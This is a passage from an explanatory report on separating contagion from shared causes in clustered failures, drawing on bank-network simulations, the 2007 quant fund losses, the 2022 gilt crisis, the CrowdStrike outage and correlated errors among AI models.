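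In the slides *Discussion of "Exploring the sources of loan default clustering"*, Schwenkler (2021) reports that models without the hidden factor tend to understate risk, while models without contagion produce forecasts that are too spread out. The second finding is plausible, because a hidden factor that has to account for every burst of defaults must vary more in the model than it does in reality.

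The result depends on the assumption that the hidden factor drifts slowly. Such a factor cannot easily produce several defaults within weeks, so the model attributes a rise in defaults just after another default to contagion. A sudden common shock that the observed factors miss could produce the same pattern. Default dates also do not show how losses spread. Schwenkler interprets the result as failures cascading through a network of connected firms, but losses could also have spread through the price of a shared asset.

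The hidden factor also partly reflects spread. Schwenkler notes that researchers first treated it as a statistical residual but now think it captures a form of contagion through information, in which investors see one firm in distress, suspect others and make it harder for those firms to borrow. The three studies make it hard to attribute corporate defaults to observed common factors alone, but they do not cleanly separate shared causes from spread.

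### Designs that can separate the causes

Researchers can better separate spread from shared causes if they know why the first party got into trouble. In the original example, customers in Bank A's region defaulted for reasons unrelated to the bond that both banks held. If Bank A then sells the bond, researchers can compare its price with the prices of similar bonds that Bank A did not own. A larger fall in the price of Bank A's bond would suggest that the sales lowered it, provided that the bond's other holders had not lent in the same region.

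Assigning ties at random also rules out homophily. If a college allocates roommates by lottery, students like Pat and Lee cannot choose each other. But roommates still share a room, and both may catch a cold from a draughty window. To isolate influence, the experimenter has to change something for only one of them. This is fairly easy with AI agents. An experimenter can instruct one randomly chosen agent to sell and compare the others' behaviour with runs in which that agent received no such instruction.

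Timing can rule out some explanations. If Bank B sold before Bank A's sale could have affected the price or reached the news, Bank A's sale did not cause Bank B's. If Bank B sold later, the delay does not prove that Bank A's sale was the cause, because a common shock may reach a weak bank before a strong one. Similarly, borrowers may default on the same day only because their interest payments were due that day.

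A researcher can also measure how similarly software agents act when they cannot observe one another. Fayaz and colleagues used this measure, called the no-peer baseline, in their experiment with 200 trading agents. Suppose agents make the same choice 85% of the time when they can read one another's messages, and isolated agents with the same information agree 80% of the time. Influence then accounts for only 5 percentage points of the agreement.

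For the comparison to be fair, the two sets of agents must differ only in what they can see. The isolated agents need separate copies of the market, or orders too small to move prices, so that prices don't link them. The experiment also needs many groups, because ten agents that influence one another do not provide ten independent observations. If isolated agents already agree almost all the time, influence will be hard to detect because agreement can barely rise further.

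The baseline does not reveal why isolated agents are alike. They may share a model, a prompt or the same news, and the experimenter has to vary these one at a time. A shared model may also make agents more receptive to one another's messages, in which case its effect and that of communication do not simply add up. An experiment that varies both might find these invented correlations between agents' trades:

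| | Agents cannot see one another | Agents can see one another |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Same model | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Communication raises the correlation by 0.10 when the agents' models differ and by 0.25 when they are the same. Sharing a model raises it by 0.30 even without communication. Together, they raise it by 0.55, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.10 and 0.30). This extra 0.15 appears only when agents both share a model and communicate, so either stopping communication or giving them different models would remove it.

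## Simulations on real balance sheets

Because researchers can't make real banks fail as an experiment, they simulate failures and their effects on other banks, using the balance sheets that banks report to their supervisors. They choose the shock, so they can run it with and without loans between banks, or with and without shared assets, and compare the losses. They have to assume how banks sell assets and how far prices then fall, because balance sheets don't show either.

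Three studies used unusually detailed data. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) compared correlated losses with contagion through loans among Austrian banks. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (Caccioli, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) added a shared asset to data on loans between Austrian banks from a few years later. *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2018) used Mexican banks' holdings of individual securities.

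| | Elsinger and colleagues | Caccioli and colleagues | Poledna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | All Austrian banks | 824 to 846 Austrian banks | 43 Mexican banks |
| Date | Mainly September 2002 | 2006 to 2008 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Loans between banks | Partly estimated | Reported | Reported |
| Shared exposures | Banks' own market and credit risks | One invented asset that all banks hold | Actual securities, without government bonds |
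| Shock | Random losses on loans and investments | A fall in the asset's price, or one bank's failure | The failure of each bank in turn |
| Price impact | None | Proportional to the failed bank's share of the system's assets | Selling 10% of a security lowers its price by 10% |

### Common losses and interbank loans in Austria

Elsinger and colleagues simulated many scenarios for losses on loans and investments. In each scenario, some banks failed because of their own losses, and others failed only because a failed bank did not repay them. They concluded that correlation between the banks' portfolios "dominates contagion as the main source of systemic risk". This correlation reflects common shocks to the portfolios. The simulation does not include asset sales by one bank that hurt another, so it does not measure the effect of fire sales.

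Failures spread through loans more often when failed banks could repay less. Elsinger and colleagues found contagion in 0.863% of scenarios when a failed bank repaid nothing, and in 0.045% when its creditors shared everything it had left, with no bankruptcy costs.

Contagion was rare but could bring down many banks. When failed banks repaid nothing, the median bank had a 0.54% chance of failing, and the median chance of failing by contagion was also 0.54%. This suggests that a typical bank's risk came almost entirely from other banks, and that it failed in more than half of the scenarios with contagion. Without bankruptcy costs, both medians fell to almost zero. Which of the two causes matters more therefore depends on whether one counts crises or failed banks, and on how well the authorities deal with the first failures.

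The two causes also worked together. The next table uses a version of the simulation in which banks first cancel out what they owe each other. This version gave almost the same results as the main one. Dividing the published frequencies gives the chances of contagion.

| Banks that fail from their own losses | Share of scenarios | Chance of contagion if failed banks repay nothing | Chance of contagion without bankruptcy costs |
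|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 98.3% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 6–10 | 0.7% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 11–20 | 0.5% | 39% | 0% |
| 21–50 | 0.4% | 71% | 2.5% |
| More than 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 58% |

Bank failures were rarely contagious unless a common shock had already ruined several banks. This is partly because twenty failed banks have more creditors than two, and partly because such a shock is likely to weaken the survivors too. In another version of the simulation, Elsinger and colleagues matched the scenarios with the worst credit losses to those with the worst market losses. The share of scenarios with contagion rose from 0.863% to 1.305%, although the loans between banks had not changed.

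### What interbank loans can add

Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, calculated limits on contagion without knowing who had lent to whom. They needed only each bank's size, leverage and connectivity (the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions).

A simple case shows why connectivity matters. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 90, including 9 to other banks. If it loses 30, its equity absorbs the first 10 and its creditors lose 20. When creditors share the loss in proportion to what they lent, the other banks lose only 2. A bank ten times as large with the same proportions would pass on 20, enough to wipe out two banks with equity of 10 each.

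This fits Glasserman and Young's finding that network effects add little to expected losses unless banks differ substantially in size. Spillovers are greatest when the first bank to fail has high leverage and connectivity. Glasserman and Young illustrate their results with European data and note that other mechanisms, such as bankruptcy costs and markdowns of loans to weakened borrowers, can magnify a shock beyond these spillovers.

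Bankruptcy costs matter because a default by itself only moves losses from the failed bank to its creditors, as in Eisenberg and Noe's procedure. A later version by Rogers and Veraart, which Caccioli and colleagues describe in their 2017 review, adds losses by assuming that a failed bank recovers only part of the value of its assets. One reason for a low recovery is a fire sale, so even a loss that reaches a creditor through a loan may have started with a fall in price.

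Low averages can also hide severe cases. Gabrieli, in *Cross border interbank contagion in the european banking sector*, used five years of data and 100 pairs of simulated networks. Average losses were fairly small, but there were rare extreme events.

### A shared asset and real loans

Caccioli and colleagues first tested the Austrian loans alone. They simulated each bank's failure in turn and assumed that its creditors recovered nothing. At most a few per cent of these failures caused another bank to fail, and those cascades were small on average. A freeze in lending, in which banks that ran out of liquid assets stopped lending, did not spread far either.

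Banks can prevent such cascades by never lending another bank more than their own equity, because no single default can then ruin the lender. A bank needs to know only its own balance sheet to follow this rule, which according to Caccioli and colleagues is law in Germany.

The protection can fail if the bank loses money elsewhere first. Suppose Bank B has equity of 10 and has lent 8 to Bank C. It could survive either Bank C's default or a loss of 3 on a bond alone. If both happen, it loses 11 and fails, and its failure may then ruin a bank that has lent to it.

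To study this combination, Caccioli and colleagues assumed that every bank held the same fraction of its assets in one invented asset, then lowered that asset's price. When the loss reached about 5% of each bank's total assets, at least 30% of the banks failed even without losses on interbank loans. Such a loss is large but not absurd, given that Austrian banks typically had a leverage of about 11. Interbank loans substantially increased the number of failures when the loss was smaller, but made little difference when it was much larger because most banks had already failed.

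In another test, the common asset's price fell only when a bank failed and sold its holdings. When about 30% of each bank's assets were in the common asset, adding losses on interbank loans to the simulation raised the chance of more than ten bankruptcies from below 2% to above 30%. Neither interbank losses nor the falling asset price did much damage alone, so most of the increase came from their interaction.

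These tests combine real loans with invented holdings, so they can't show how much Austrian banks' portfolios actually overlapped. They do show that a network can look safe in a test of loans alone and still be dangerous when prices fall.

### Actual securities in Mexico

The Mexican data list every security each bank held on each day. From these holdings, Poledna and colleagues calculated how much each bank would lose if another sold its entire portfolio. They assumed that selling a given percentage of a security lowers its price by the same percentage.

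Suppose a bond issue is worth 100, and two banks hold 30 and 10 of it. If the larger bank sells, the price falls by 30% and the smaller bank loses 3. If the smaller bank sells, the price falls by 10% and the larger bank also loses 3.

Across all the banks, these indirect exposures came to about 1,000 billion pesos, roughly three times the direct exposures of 330 billion. But this total includes what each bank would lose through its own sales. In the example, the larger bank would lose 9 by selling its bonds and the smaller bank would lose 1, so only 6 of the total of 16 passes from one bank to the other. Poledna and colleagues note that a bank's loss from its own sales is typically larger than its exposure to any other bank, so the three-to-one ratio overstates how much more contagion indirect exposures could cause.

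To trace losses beyond the first round, they used DebtRank, a measure in which a bank can pass on losses before it fails. A bank that has lost 40% of its equity passes on 40% of the losses its failure would cause. Each bank does this only once, which stops losses from circulating forever. The result is the share of the network's total value that one bank's distress could affect.

The combined DebtRank was always larger than the sum of the separate results for direct and indirect exposures. This can happen even if no bank reaches a threshold, because losses can pass from one channel to the other. Suppose Bank A fails, and Bank B, which lent to it, loses 40% of its equity. Bank C has no loans to either bank, but it holds the same securities as Bank B and would lose half its equity if Bank B sold everything. No other bank holds the same securities as Bank A, so its failure can affect Bank C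 only through Bank B's loan to Bank A and then the securities that Banks B and C share.

| Channels in the simulation | Bank B loses | Bank C loses |
|---|---|---|
| Loans only | 40% of its equity | Nothing |
| Shared securities only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | 40% of its equity | 20% of its equity |

Bank C's loss depends on the assumption that Bank B sells 40% of its portfolio after losing 40% of its equity, which is close to leverage targeting. If banks sold only after failing, Bank C would lose nothing.

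Poledna and colleagues conclude that looking only at direct exposures understates systemic risk by up to 50%. Their other results imply a larger gap. Direct exposures contributed less risk than indirect ones, and the combined risk exceeded the sum of the two, so direct exposures alone must account for less than half of the total. Either way, an authority that monitored only contracts between these banks would miss much of the simulated risk.

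The size of an exposure was also a poor guide to its danger. Among small and medium-sized exposures, the amount each one added to the system's expected loss varied by a factor of about a thousand. This amount depended on the condition of all the banks in the network, not only the two involved.

### Price impact and the order of sales

The Mexican estimate depends on the assumed price impact. Under a proportional rule, halving the price impact halves every indirect exposure, so the comparison with direct exposures is easy to recalculate.

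| Fall in price when banks sell 10% of a security | Indirect exposures, in billions of pesos | Ratio to direct exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 500 | 1.5 |
| 3.3% | 330 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.3 |

The indirect exposures are larger only if selling 10% of a security lowers its price by more than about 3.3%. Leaving out self-inflicted losses would raise this break-even point. Poledna and colleagues also propose the curved price rule from the earlier bank-asset network. With the same setting, which they give as an example, selling half of a security lowers its price by 41% instead of 50%. The curve matters for very large sales, but it does not test whether the market is several times deeper than they assumed.

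Losses can grow faster than price impact when sales cause further sales. In the earlier example of a leverage spiral with one common asset, doubling the price impact raised the combined losses of Banks A and B from 6.3 to 16.3, while an estimate based on one round of sales would only have doubled. A study that reports a single figure for fire-sale losses therefore needs to show how that figure changes with the price rule.

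The order of sales matters when a bank sells only part of its portfolio. Suppose a bank has equity of 10 and assets of 100, made up of 20 in liquid assets, 60 in an illiquid bond and 20 in loans that it cannot sell. It loses money on the loans and sells assets to restore its leverage of 10.

| Initial loss | Total sale needed | Bond sold if it sells both assets in proportion | Bond sold if it sells liquid assets first | Bond sold if it sells the bond first |
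|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 13.5 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 16 | 36 |
| 6 | 54 | 40.5 | 34 | 54 |

The order in which a bank sells its assets can determine whether a small loss causes a fire sale. The order matters less when the loss is large, because the bank has to sell most of both assets anyway. Greenwood and colleagues' formula assumes proportional sales, so it could greatly overstate the effect of a small shock on banks that use their liquid assets first. But a bank that expects conditions to worsen might keep those assets and sell the bond.

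### Coarse data and missing holders

Results also depend on how finely the data divide assets. According to Poledna and colleagues, studies of common exposures in the European Union (Greenwood and colleagues) and the United States (Duarte and Eisenbach) used data on whole asset classes. Suppose Bank A holds 40 of one company's bonds and Bank B holds 40 of another's. Data on asset classes would show these holdings overlapping completely, while data on individual securities would show no overlap. Neither measure is quite right if the same investors usually buy both bonds. Heavy sales of one bond could then leave those investors with less money for the other and lower its price too.

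Gaps in loan data can matter just as much. In September 2002, the Austrian register of large loans left out about 60% of the average bank's lending. Elsinger and colleagues also had to estimate part of the network of loans between banks. In one test, they ignored what they knew about its structure and spread each bank's interbank loans as widely as possible, keeping the banks' total lending to one another the same. The share of scenarios with contagion rose from 0.863% to 2.020% when failed banks repaid nothing. Without bankruptcy costs, it rose about twentyfold, from 0.045% to 0.920%.

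Investors other than banks also hold the assets that banks sell. The Austrian test with an invented asset set the price fall as if banks owned all of it, so when a bank with 10% of the banking system's assets failed, the asset's price fell by 10%. Caccioli and colleagues acknowledge that this may be severe because investors outside the banking system may hold much of the asset. If banks owned only a quarter of it, the failed bank would be selling 2.5% of the total, and under the same rule the price would fall by 2.5%.

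Leaving out other investors can also make losses look too small. In the example of the Mexican bond issue, suppose a pension fund owns the remaining 60. When the larger bank sells its 30, the other bank loses 3 but the pension fund loses 18. A study of banks alone would count only the 3. It would also miss any further fall in price if the pension fund, or an insurer with a similar portfolio, then sold.

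Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk*, studied a wider range of investors, using US regulatory filings from 1999 to 2013 that included the holdings of hedge funds, mutual funds, pension funds and brokers. For each pair of institutions, they counted the securities that both held. They compared this count with the overlap expected if holdings were random, but each institution kept roughly the same number of holdings and each security roughly the same number of holders. This comparison accounts for portfolio size, since two very large portfolios may share 50 securities by chance, while the same overlap between two small ones would be much less likely.

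At the end of 2006, Gualdi and colleagues' network contained 1,293 institutions and 93,602 significant overlaps, or about 145 per institution. The average number of overlaps per institution peaked a few months before prices began to fall in the financial crisis, then dropped sharply in 2008. By the end of 2013, it had returned to a level last seen in 2007. They caution that the timing could be a coincidence, since their data include only one large crisis.

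The study measured overlap but did not simulate losses. Its test records whether an institution holds a security, not how much it holds, so overlaps could be most numerous when forced sales would do less damage than at other times. Institutions with significant overlaps tended to lose money in falling markets and gain in rising ones. Forced sales could contribute to the losses, but so could a shared preference for shares that move more than the market.

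### When institutions do not wait

These simulations start from holdings on a particular date and change them only when a rule requires it. Sasidevan and Bertschinger, in *Systemic Risk: Fire-Walling Financial Systems Using Network-Based Approaches*, doubt that banks would stay passive if they knew a borrower might default or heard of trouble elsewhere.

If Bank B learns that Bank A may soon have to sell, it can sell the shared bond first. Bank B gets a better price, but its sale causes Bank A a loss that might force Bank A to sell. A simulation would show no damage at this stage if losses spread only after a bank fails, or if banks sell only after breaching a leverage limit, as under Cont and Schaanning's rule.

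Investors who would normally buy the bond may also keep their cash. The same sale then lowers the price further, and a price rule based on normal trading underestimates the loss. A bank might likewise stop lending before it runs out of liquid assets, although it cannot always do so at once. Caccioli and colleagues note that banks have contractual obligations to lend, and that Austrian savings and cooperative banks often manage their liquid assets centrally.

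Given enough time, banks can also make themselves safer by selling gradually, hedging or building up equity. Caccioli and colleagues consider a loss of 5% of assets feasible in a bad scenario that lasts several years, but point out that earnings on other assets could offset part of it. A simulation that applies the whole loss in one day leaves out this income.

The same difficulty affects the Austrian estimates. In the main version, Elsinger and colleagues assumed that banks held their market investments unchanged for ten trading days. When they used three months and rescaled monthly data, the share of scenarios with contagion rose from 0.863% to 3.179%, assuming failed banks repaid nothing. They attribute the increase to the more extreme returns in those data. But a bank that was losing money would have had three months to change its portfolio, and its sales could have lowered the prices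 of assets that other banks held.

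## Episodes in which unconnected parties lost together

Studies of real crises can use actual sales and prices instead of a simulation's assumptions, but outsiders often cannot see who sold or why. Researchers studying the losses of August 2007 had only share prices and other public data, while those studying the British bond crisis of 2022 had records of almost every trade.

### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

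In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds with long records of steady profits lost large sums within three days. They were quantitative funds, which use statistical models to choose among hundreds or thousands of shares. Most were also market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. To sell short, a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on a market-neutral fund. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, while other types of hedge fund reported no major losses on the first two of those days.

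Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' holdings or trades, so they calculated how a simple strategy of the same general kind would have performed on about 3,600 US shares. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the difference. If three shares return 3%, 0% and −3%, it shorts the first, takes no position in the second and buys an equal amount of the third. It makes money when prices partly reverse, as they usually did.

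The strategy also helps to detect large liquidations. When a fund takes several days to sell a big holding, the price may fall day after day. The strategy then buys the share after the first fall and loses money on the next.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Simulated strategy | Strategy with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
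| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The figures in the last column are for a fund whose long and short positions add up to eight times its capital. Khandani and Lo chose this leverage because the strategy had become less profitable as more money competed for the same opportunities. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund in 2006 would have needed about four times the leverage.

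A leveraged fund that kept its positions all week, resetting them to the same size each day, would have lost only 1.7%, but one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost 25%. Many funds cut their positions before Friday, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Each had good reason to reduce its risk, but Khandani and Lo argue that by doing so together they caused much of Thursday's loss.

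They infer that the losses began when someone quickly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general sale of shares is an unlikely cause. Closing a market-neutral portfolio means selling some shares and buying back others, which can leave the index almost unchanged. The strategy's losses on those two days were also heaviest in some groups of medium-sized companies. These were probably the most attractive to such funds, because small companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest companies offered little profit. Friday's rebound suggests that the earlier price changes came from pressure to trade, since bad news about the companies would have affected prices for longer.

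Separately managed funds could easily have held similar portfolios because they searched the same historical data for profitable patterns, and many used standard risk models from the same few vendors. The shared models resemble the uniform risk models discussed earlier, but here they may have led funds to choose the same shares in the first place. Khandani and Lo argue that such overlap was likely but do not measure it.

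They also imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If a large fund abandons this strategy, the other funds using it lose money, even though the rule is pointless. The losses of August 2007 therefore do not show that the funds' methods of choosing shares had stopped working, but they do suggest that the funds' risk estimates, which relied on past prices, missed the danger of other funds holding the same positions.

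The same simulated strategy was largely unaffected in August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that mainly traded bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms traded both bonds and shares, more money followed strategies like this one, and funds used more leverage. They suspect that losses on US mortgages led at least one firm to sell its shares in 2007, but could not tell whether the first sales were forced or voluntary, or whether they came from one firm or several.

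Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used records of individual transactions. Its simulations point to a brief unwinding on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. They also suggest that market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew from 8 August, so some of the later losses may have come from a lack of buyers rather than from more selling. Using portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares, Khandani and Lo also found evidence that the unwinding began in July and continued until the end of the year. The transaction records do not name the traders, so the overlap between funds is still an inference.

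### British government bonds in 2022

When interest rates fall, British pension schemes that promise payments decades ahead need more money today to cover them. A payment of £100 due in 40 years requires about £21 today if the money earns 4% a year, but about £31 if it earns 3%. Long-dated gilts, which are British government bonds, offset this risk because their prices rise when rates fall. Many schemes wanted this protection without putting all their money into gilts, so they used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' own money would cover.

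*Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses regulatory records of virtually all trades in gilts and of related loans and derivatives. At the start of September 2022, the LDI funds in its data had assets of about £300 billion and leverage of 1.9. As gilt prices fell and the funds borrowed more, leverage rose to nearly 2.4. On 23 September, the government announced a "mini-budget" of expansionary measures. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than one percentage point in four days, so their price fell steeply. According to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*, most pension schemes had tested their plans against a rise of only one point.

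Higher interest rates reduced the present value of the schemes' pension promises by more than they reduced the value of their assets, so the schemes were not becoming insolvent. But the LDI funds had to find cash or collateral at once. Jon Hall (2023), a Bank of England policymaker, said in a speech at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research that leverage had caused a liquidity problem for pension funds but not a solvency problem.

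Pinter and colleagues give an example of a scheme that has £100 and wants to own £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself and gilts fall by 20%, it has gilts worth £120 to cover a debt of £50. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the fund with gilts worth £120 and a debt of £120. The scheme has lost £30 either way and still has £70. In the second case, however, that £70 is outside the fund, which has to sell gilts unless the money arrives in time.

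The schemes had plenty of money in total. The LDI funds' debt in early September was only about 9% of the combined assets of the funds and the pension schemes that owned them. But moving money from a scheme to a fund could require approval from the scheme's trustees. Pooled funds also had to coordinate their investors, typically more than 20 smaller schemes, and each scheme had a reason to wait for the others to pay first. In the first week after the mini-budget, pooled funds sold about 12 percentage points more of their gilts than comparable funds with a single investor.

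Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, also said the forced sellers were pooled funds, according to Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil*. Hall said that separately managed accounts, which covered roughly 85% of the hedged pension liabilities, had generally coped well. A small part of the market can therefore cause much of the damage if its investors all have to sell at once.

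The mini-budget would have lowered gilt prices even without forced sales. To isolate the effect of the sales, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity traded in the same hour. They classed a gilt as heavily exposed if the share of it held by LDI funds at the start of September was in the top third. Prices of heavily exposed gilts and the others moved similarly before the mini-budget, but by 27 September the heavily exposed gilts had fallen 6.87% relative to the others. The gap had disappeared by the end of October, which makes it unlikely that the funds had sold because they knew something about the gilts that others did not.

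Gilts with maturities of 10 to 30 years fell by about 15% on average, so Pinter and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to LDI sales. This estimate is much rougher than the 6.87%, which measures the gap between two groups of gilts. Applying that gap to all gilts could overstate the effect of LDI sales, because many gilts were less exposed to them, or understate it, because heavy sales of one gilt may lower the prices of similar ones. When Pinter and colleagues compared the most and least exposed thirds without matching maturities, the gap was 16.7%. They treat this as an upper limit, since LDI funds held longer-dated gilts, which would have fallen further anyway.

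The funds sold £25.3 billion of gilts between the mini-budget and the end of October, but only about 30% of this before the Bank of England intervened on 28 September. Prices may have fallen so far on these early sales partly because potential buyers waited. Hedge funds had profited from the fall in gilt prices and could afford to buy. Yet 44% of their purchases in the two weeks after the mini-budget came in the few hours before the Bank announced its intervention. Pinter and colleagues think hedge funds were trying to buy at the lowest price, though they call this evidence only indicative.

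The Bank offered to buy long-dated gilts until 14 October and bought £19.3 billion in total. The price gap closed when the purchases began, but reopened to 7.77% on 11 October, the day the Bank extended the programme to inflation-linked gilts, before shrinking again. Pinter and colleagues argue that the fixed end date gave pension schemes a reason to move money into their LDI funds quickly. Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024), which summarises research by Bank staff, uses an economic model to argue that the purchases calmed the market without materially changing monetary policy, and that this was possible only because they were temporary.

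British life insurers held similar assets to the forced sellers and had to make nearly £70 billion of collateral payments on derivatives in the third quarter of 2022, but they sold almost no gilts. Pinter and colleagues attribute this to insurers holding their debts on their own balance sheets, where they could use their other assets to meet the payments. The forced sellers also had similar debts and similar difficulty in raising cash, so owning the same bonds does not alone explain who had to sell.

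Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, found that the cost of trading bonds also rose sharply for investors outside the LDI, pension and insurance sectors. An investor with no debts and no stake in an LDI fund could therefore lose money if it had to sell a gilt that week.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The company's analysis found that the file called for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. The software then tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run essential services, so airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems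 on the same day.

These organisations shared a supplier but did not need to deal with each other. If one airline had not used Falcon, the others' computers would still have crashed. The crashes were a pure common shock because no falling price connected the organisations.

The shared cause is much easier to establish here than in a market. Computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file were unaffected, as were those running macOS or Linux. Engineers could also examine the file and identify the exact fault, whereas the cause of a fall in share prices cannot be inspected as directly.

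Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already failed. Staff had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, so each organisation's losses depended on how quickly it could recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines returned to normal sooner. A common shock had caused the failures, but some later losses spread through direct ties between companies and their customers, as when the cancellations harmed passengers who had never used Falcon.

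### Leveraged bets on AI shares in July 2026

Investors can also crowd into the same shares because they have the same view of the future. In July 2026, growing doubts about whether companies could sustain their spending on AI caused losses at many funds that had bet on the technology. According to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff*, the highly leveraged fund Situational Awareness lost 67% in the month. It sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a 10% discount to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral. Two other funds with large bets on technology, Whale Rock and Altimeter, lost 21.7% and 11%. Viking, which had little exposure to AI, lost 0.2%.

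As in the first days of the 2007 episode, the broad market showed little sign of the trouble. Insider.gr's *Το μεγάλο sell off στις μετοχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that the S&P 500 lost only 0.1% in July, while a Goldman Sachs basket of volatile shares with strong recent gains had its worst month since November 2000. The research firm PivotalPath told Bloomberg that hedge funds' exposure to such shares and to crowded bets on rising prices had been historically high.

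These reports show that some funds had similar exposures and that at least one had to sell. They do not separate the effect of forced sales from the effect of doubts about AI spending, which would have lowered share prices anyway. The sale to Citadel may have limited the losses. Bloomberg reports that it calmed fears of wider selling, and AI shares then partly recovered.

### What a single episode can establish

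An episode can show that a mechanism operates and expose a mistake in a model. In the bank-asset network of Caccioli and colleagues, for example, banks sell only after becoming insolvent. A model of British pension schemes with the same rule would have predicted no forced sales in September 2022, because the schemes' solvency was improving. It would have left out the slow transfer of cash between the schemes and their LDI funds, which does not appear on a balance sheet for the whole sector.

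Separating the losses caused by shared holdings from those caused by direct ties is much harder. LDI funds could harm one another by selling even if they had not lent to one another, but each owed money to lenders who could demand collateral. The funds would not have had to sell without those debts, and their sales would have done less harm to one another if their portfolios had not overlapped. Because the loss depended on both the debts and the overlap, there is no unique way to divide it between them.

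A few crises also cannot show how often crowding leads to one. Suppose a researcher finds crowded positions in eight of ten crises. If positions were also crowded in 72 of 90 calm periods, the proportion is 80% in both cases, and a crisis was no more likely when positions were crowded. Khandani and Lo's comparison with August 1998 helps a little, but too much else had changed by 2007 for a comparison with one earlier month to be conclusive. A better test would measure crowding continuously, as Gualdi and colleagues did for overlapping portfolios, but over a period that includes several crises.

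## Tests of whether AI models make the same mistakes

A researcher can test whether AI models make the same choices independently by putting the same question to many models separately and comparing the answers. Nobody can run a similar test on the funds involved in August 2007, because that would require rerunning the events to see what each fund would have done by itself.

### Separately built systems that fail together

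Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. To make software more reliable, several teams can write the same program and let a majority vote decide the output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and failures are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions written separately from one specification. According to Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, each version went through a million automated tests, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Programs can fail together even when each is good, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the individual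 versions were extremely reliable.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether machine-learning systems that share components fail the same people, a pattern they call outcome homogenisation. They divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants and both misjudge the same 4%, the ratio is 4% divided by 1% (10% of 10%), or 4.

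In one experiment, researchers trained systems for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. Systems trained on the same people's records generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on separate samples from the same population. The error rates were almost identical, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some on CLIP, a foundation model for images. They expected the systems built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than those built from scratch, but found the opposite. They conjecture that the systems built from scratch all learned the quirks of one photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

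Outcomes were also more homogeneous, for both images and text, when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they adjusted the whole model. But a method that left 99.92% of a language model's parameters unchanged produced outcomes about as varied as adjusting them all did, so the share of unchanged parameters is a poor guide to how homogeneous outcomes will be. A firm that only writes a prompt also leaves the model unchanged, but these experiments did not test prompts.

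### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and one by Stanford University (HELM). They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
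| Items per model | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 pairs of résumé and job |
| Measure of similarity | Same answer when both are wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Correlation of differences from human ratings |
| Typical result | 42% | 60% | 0.65 |
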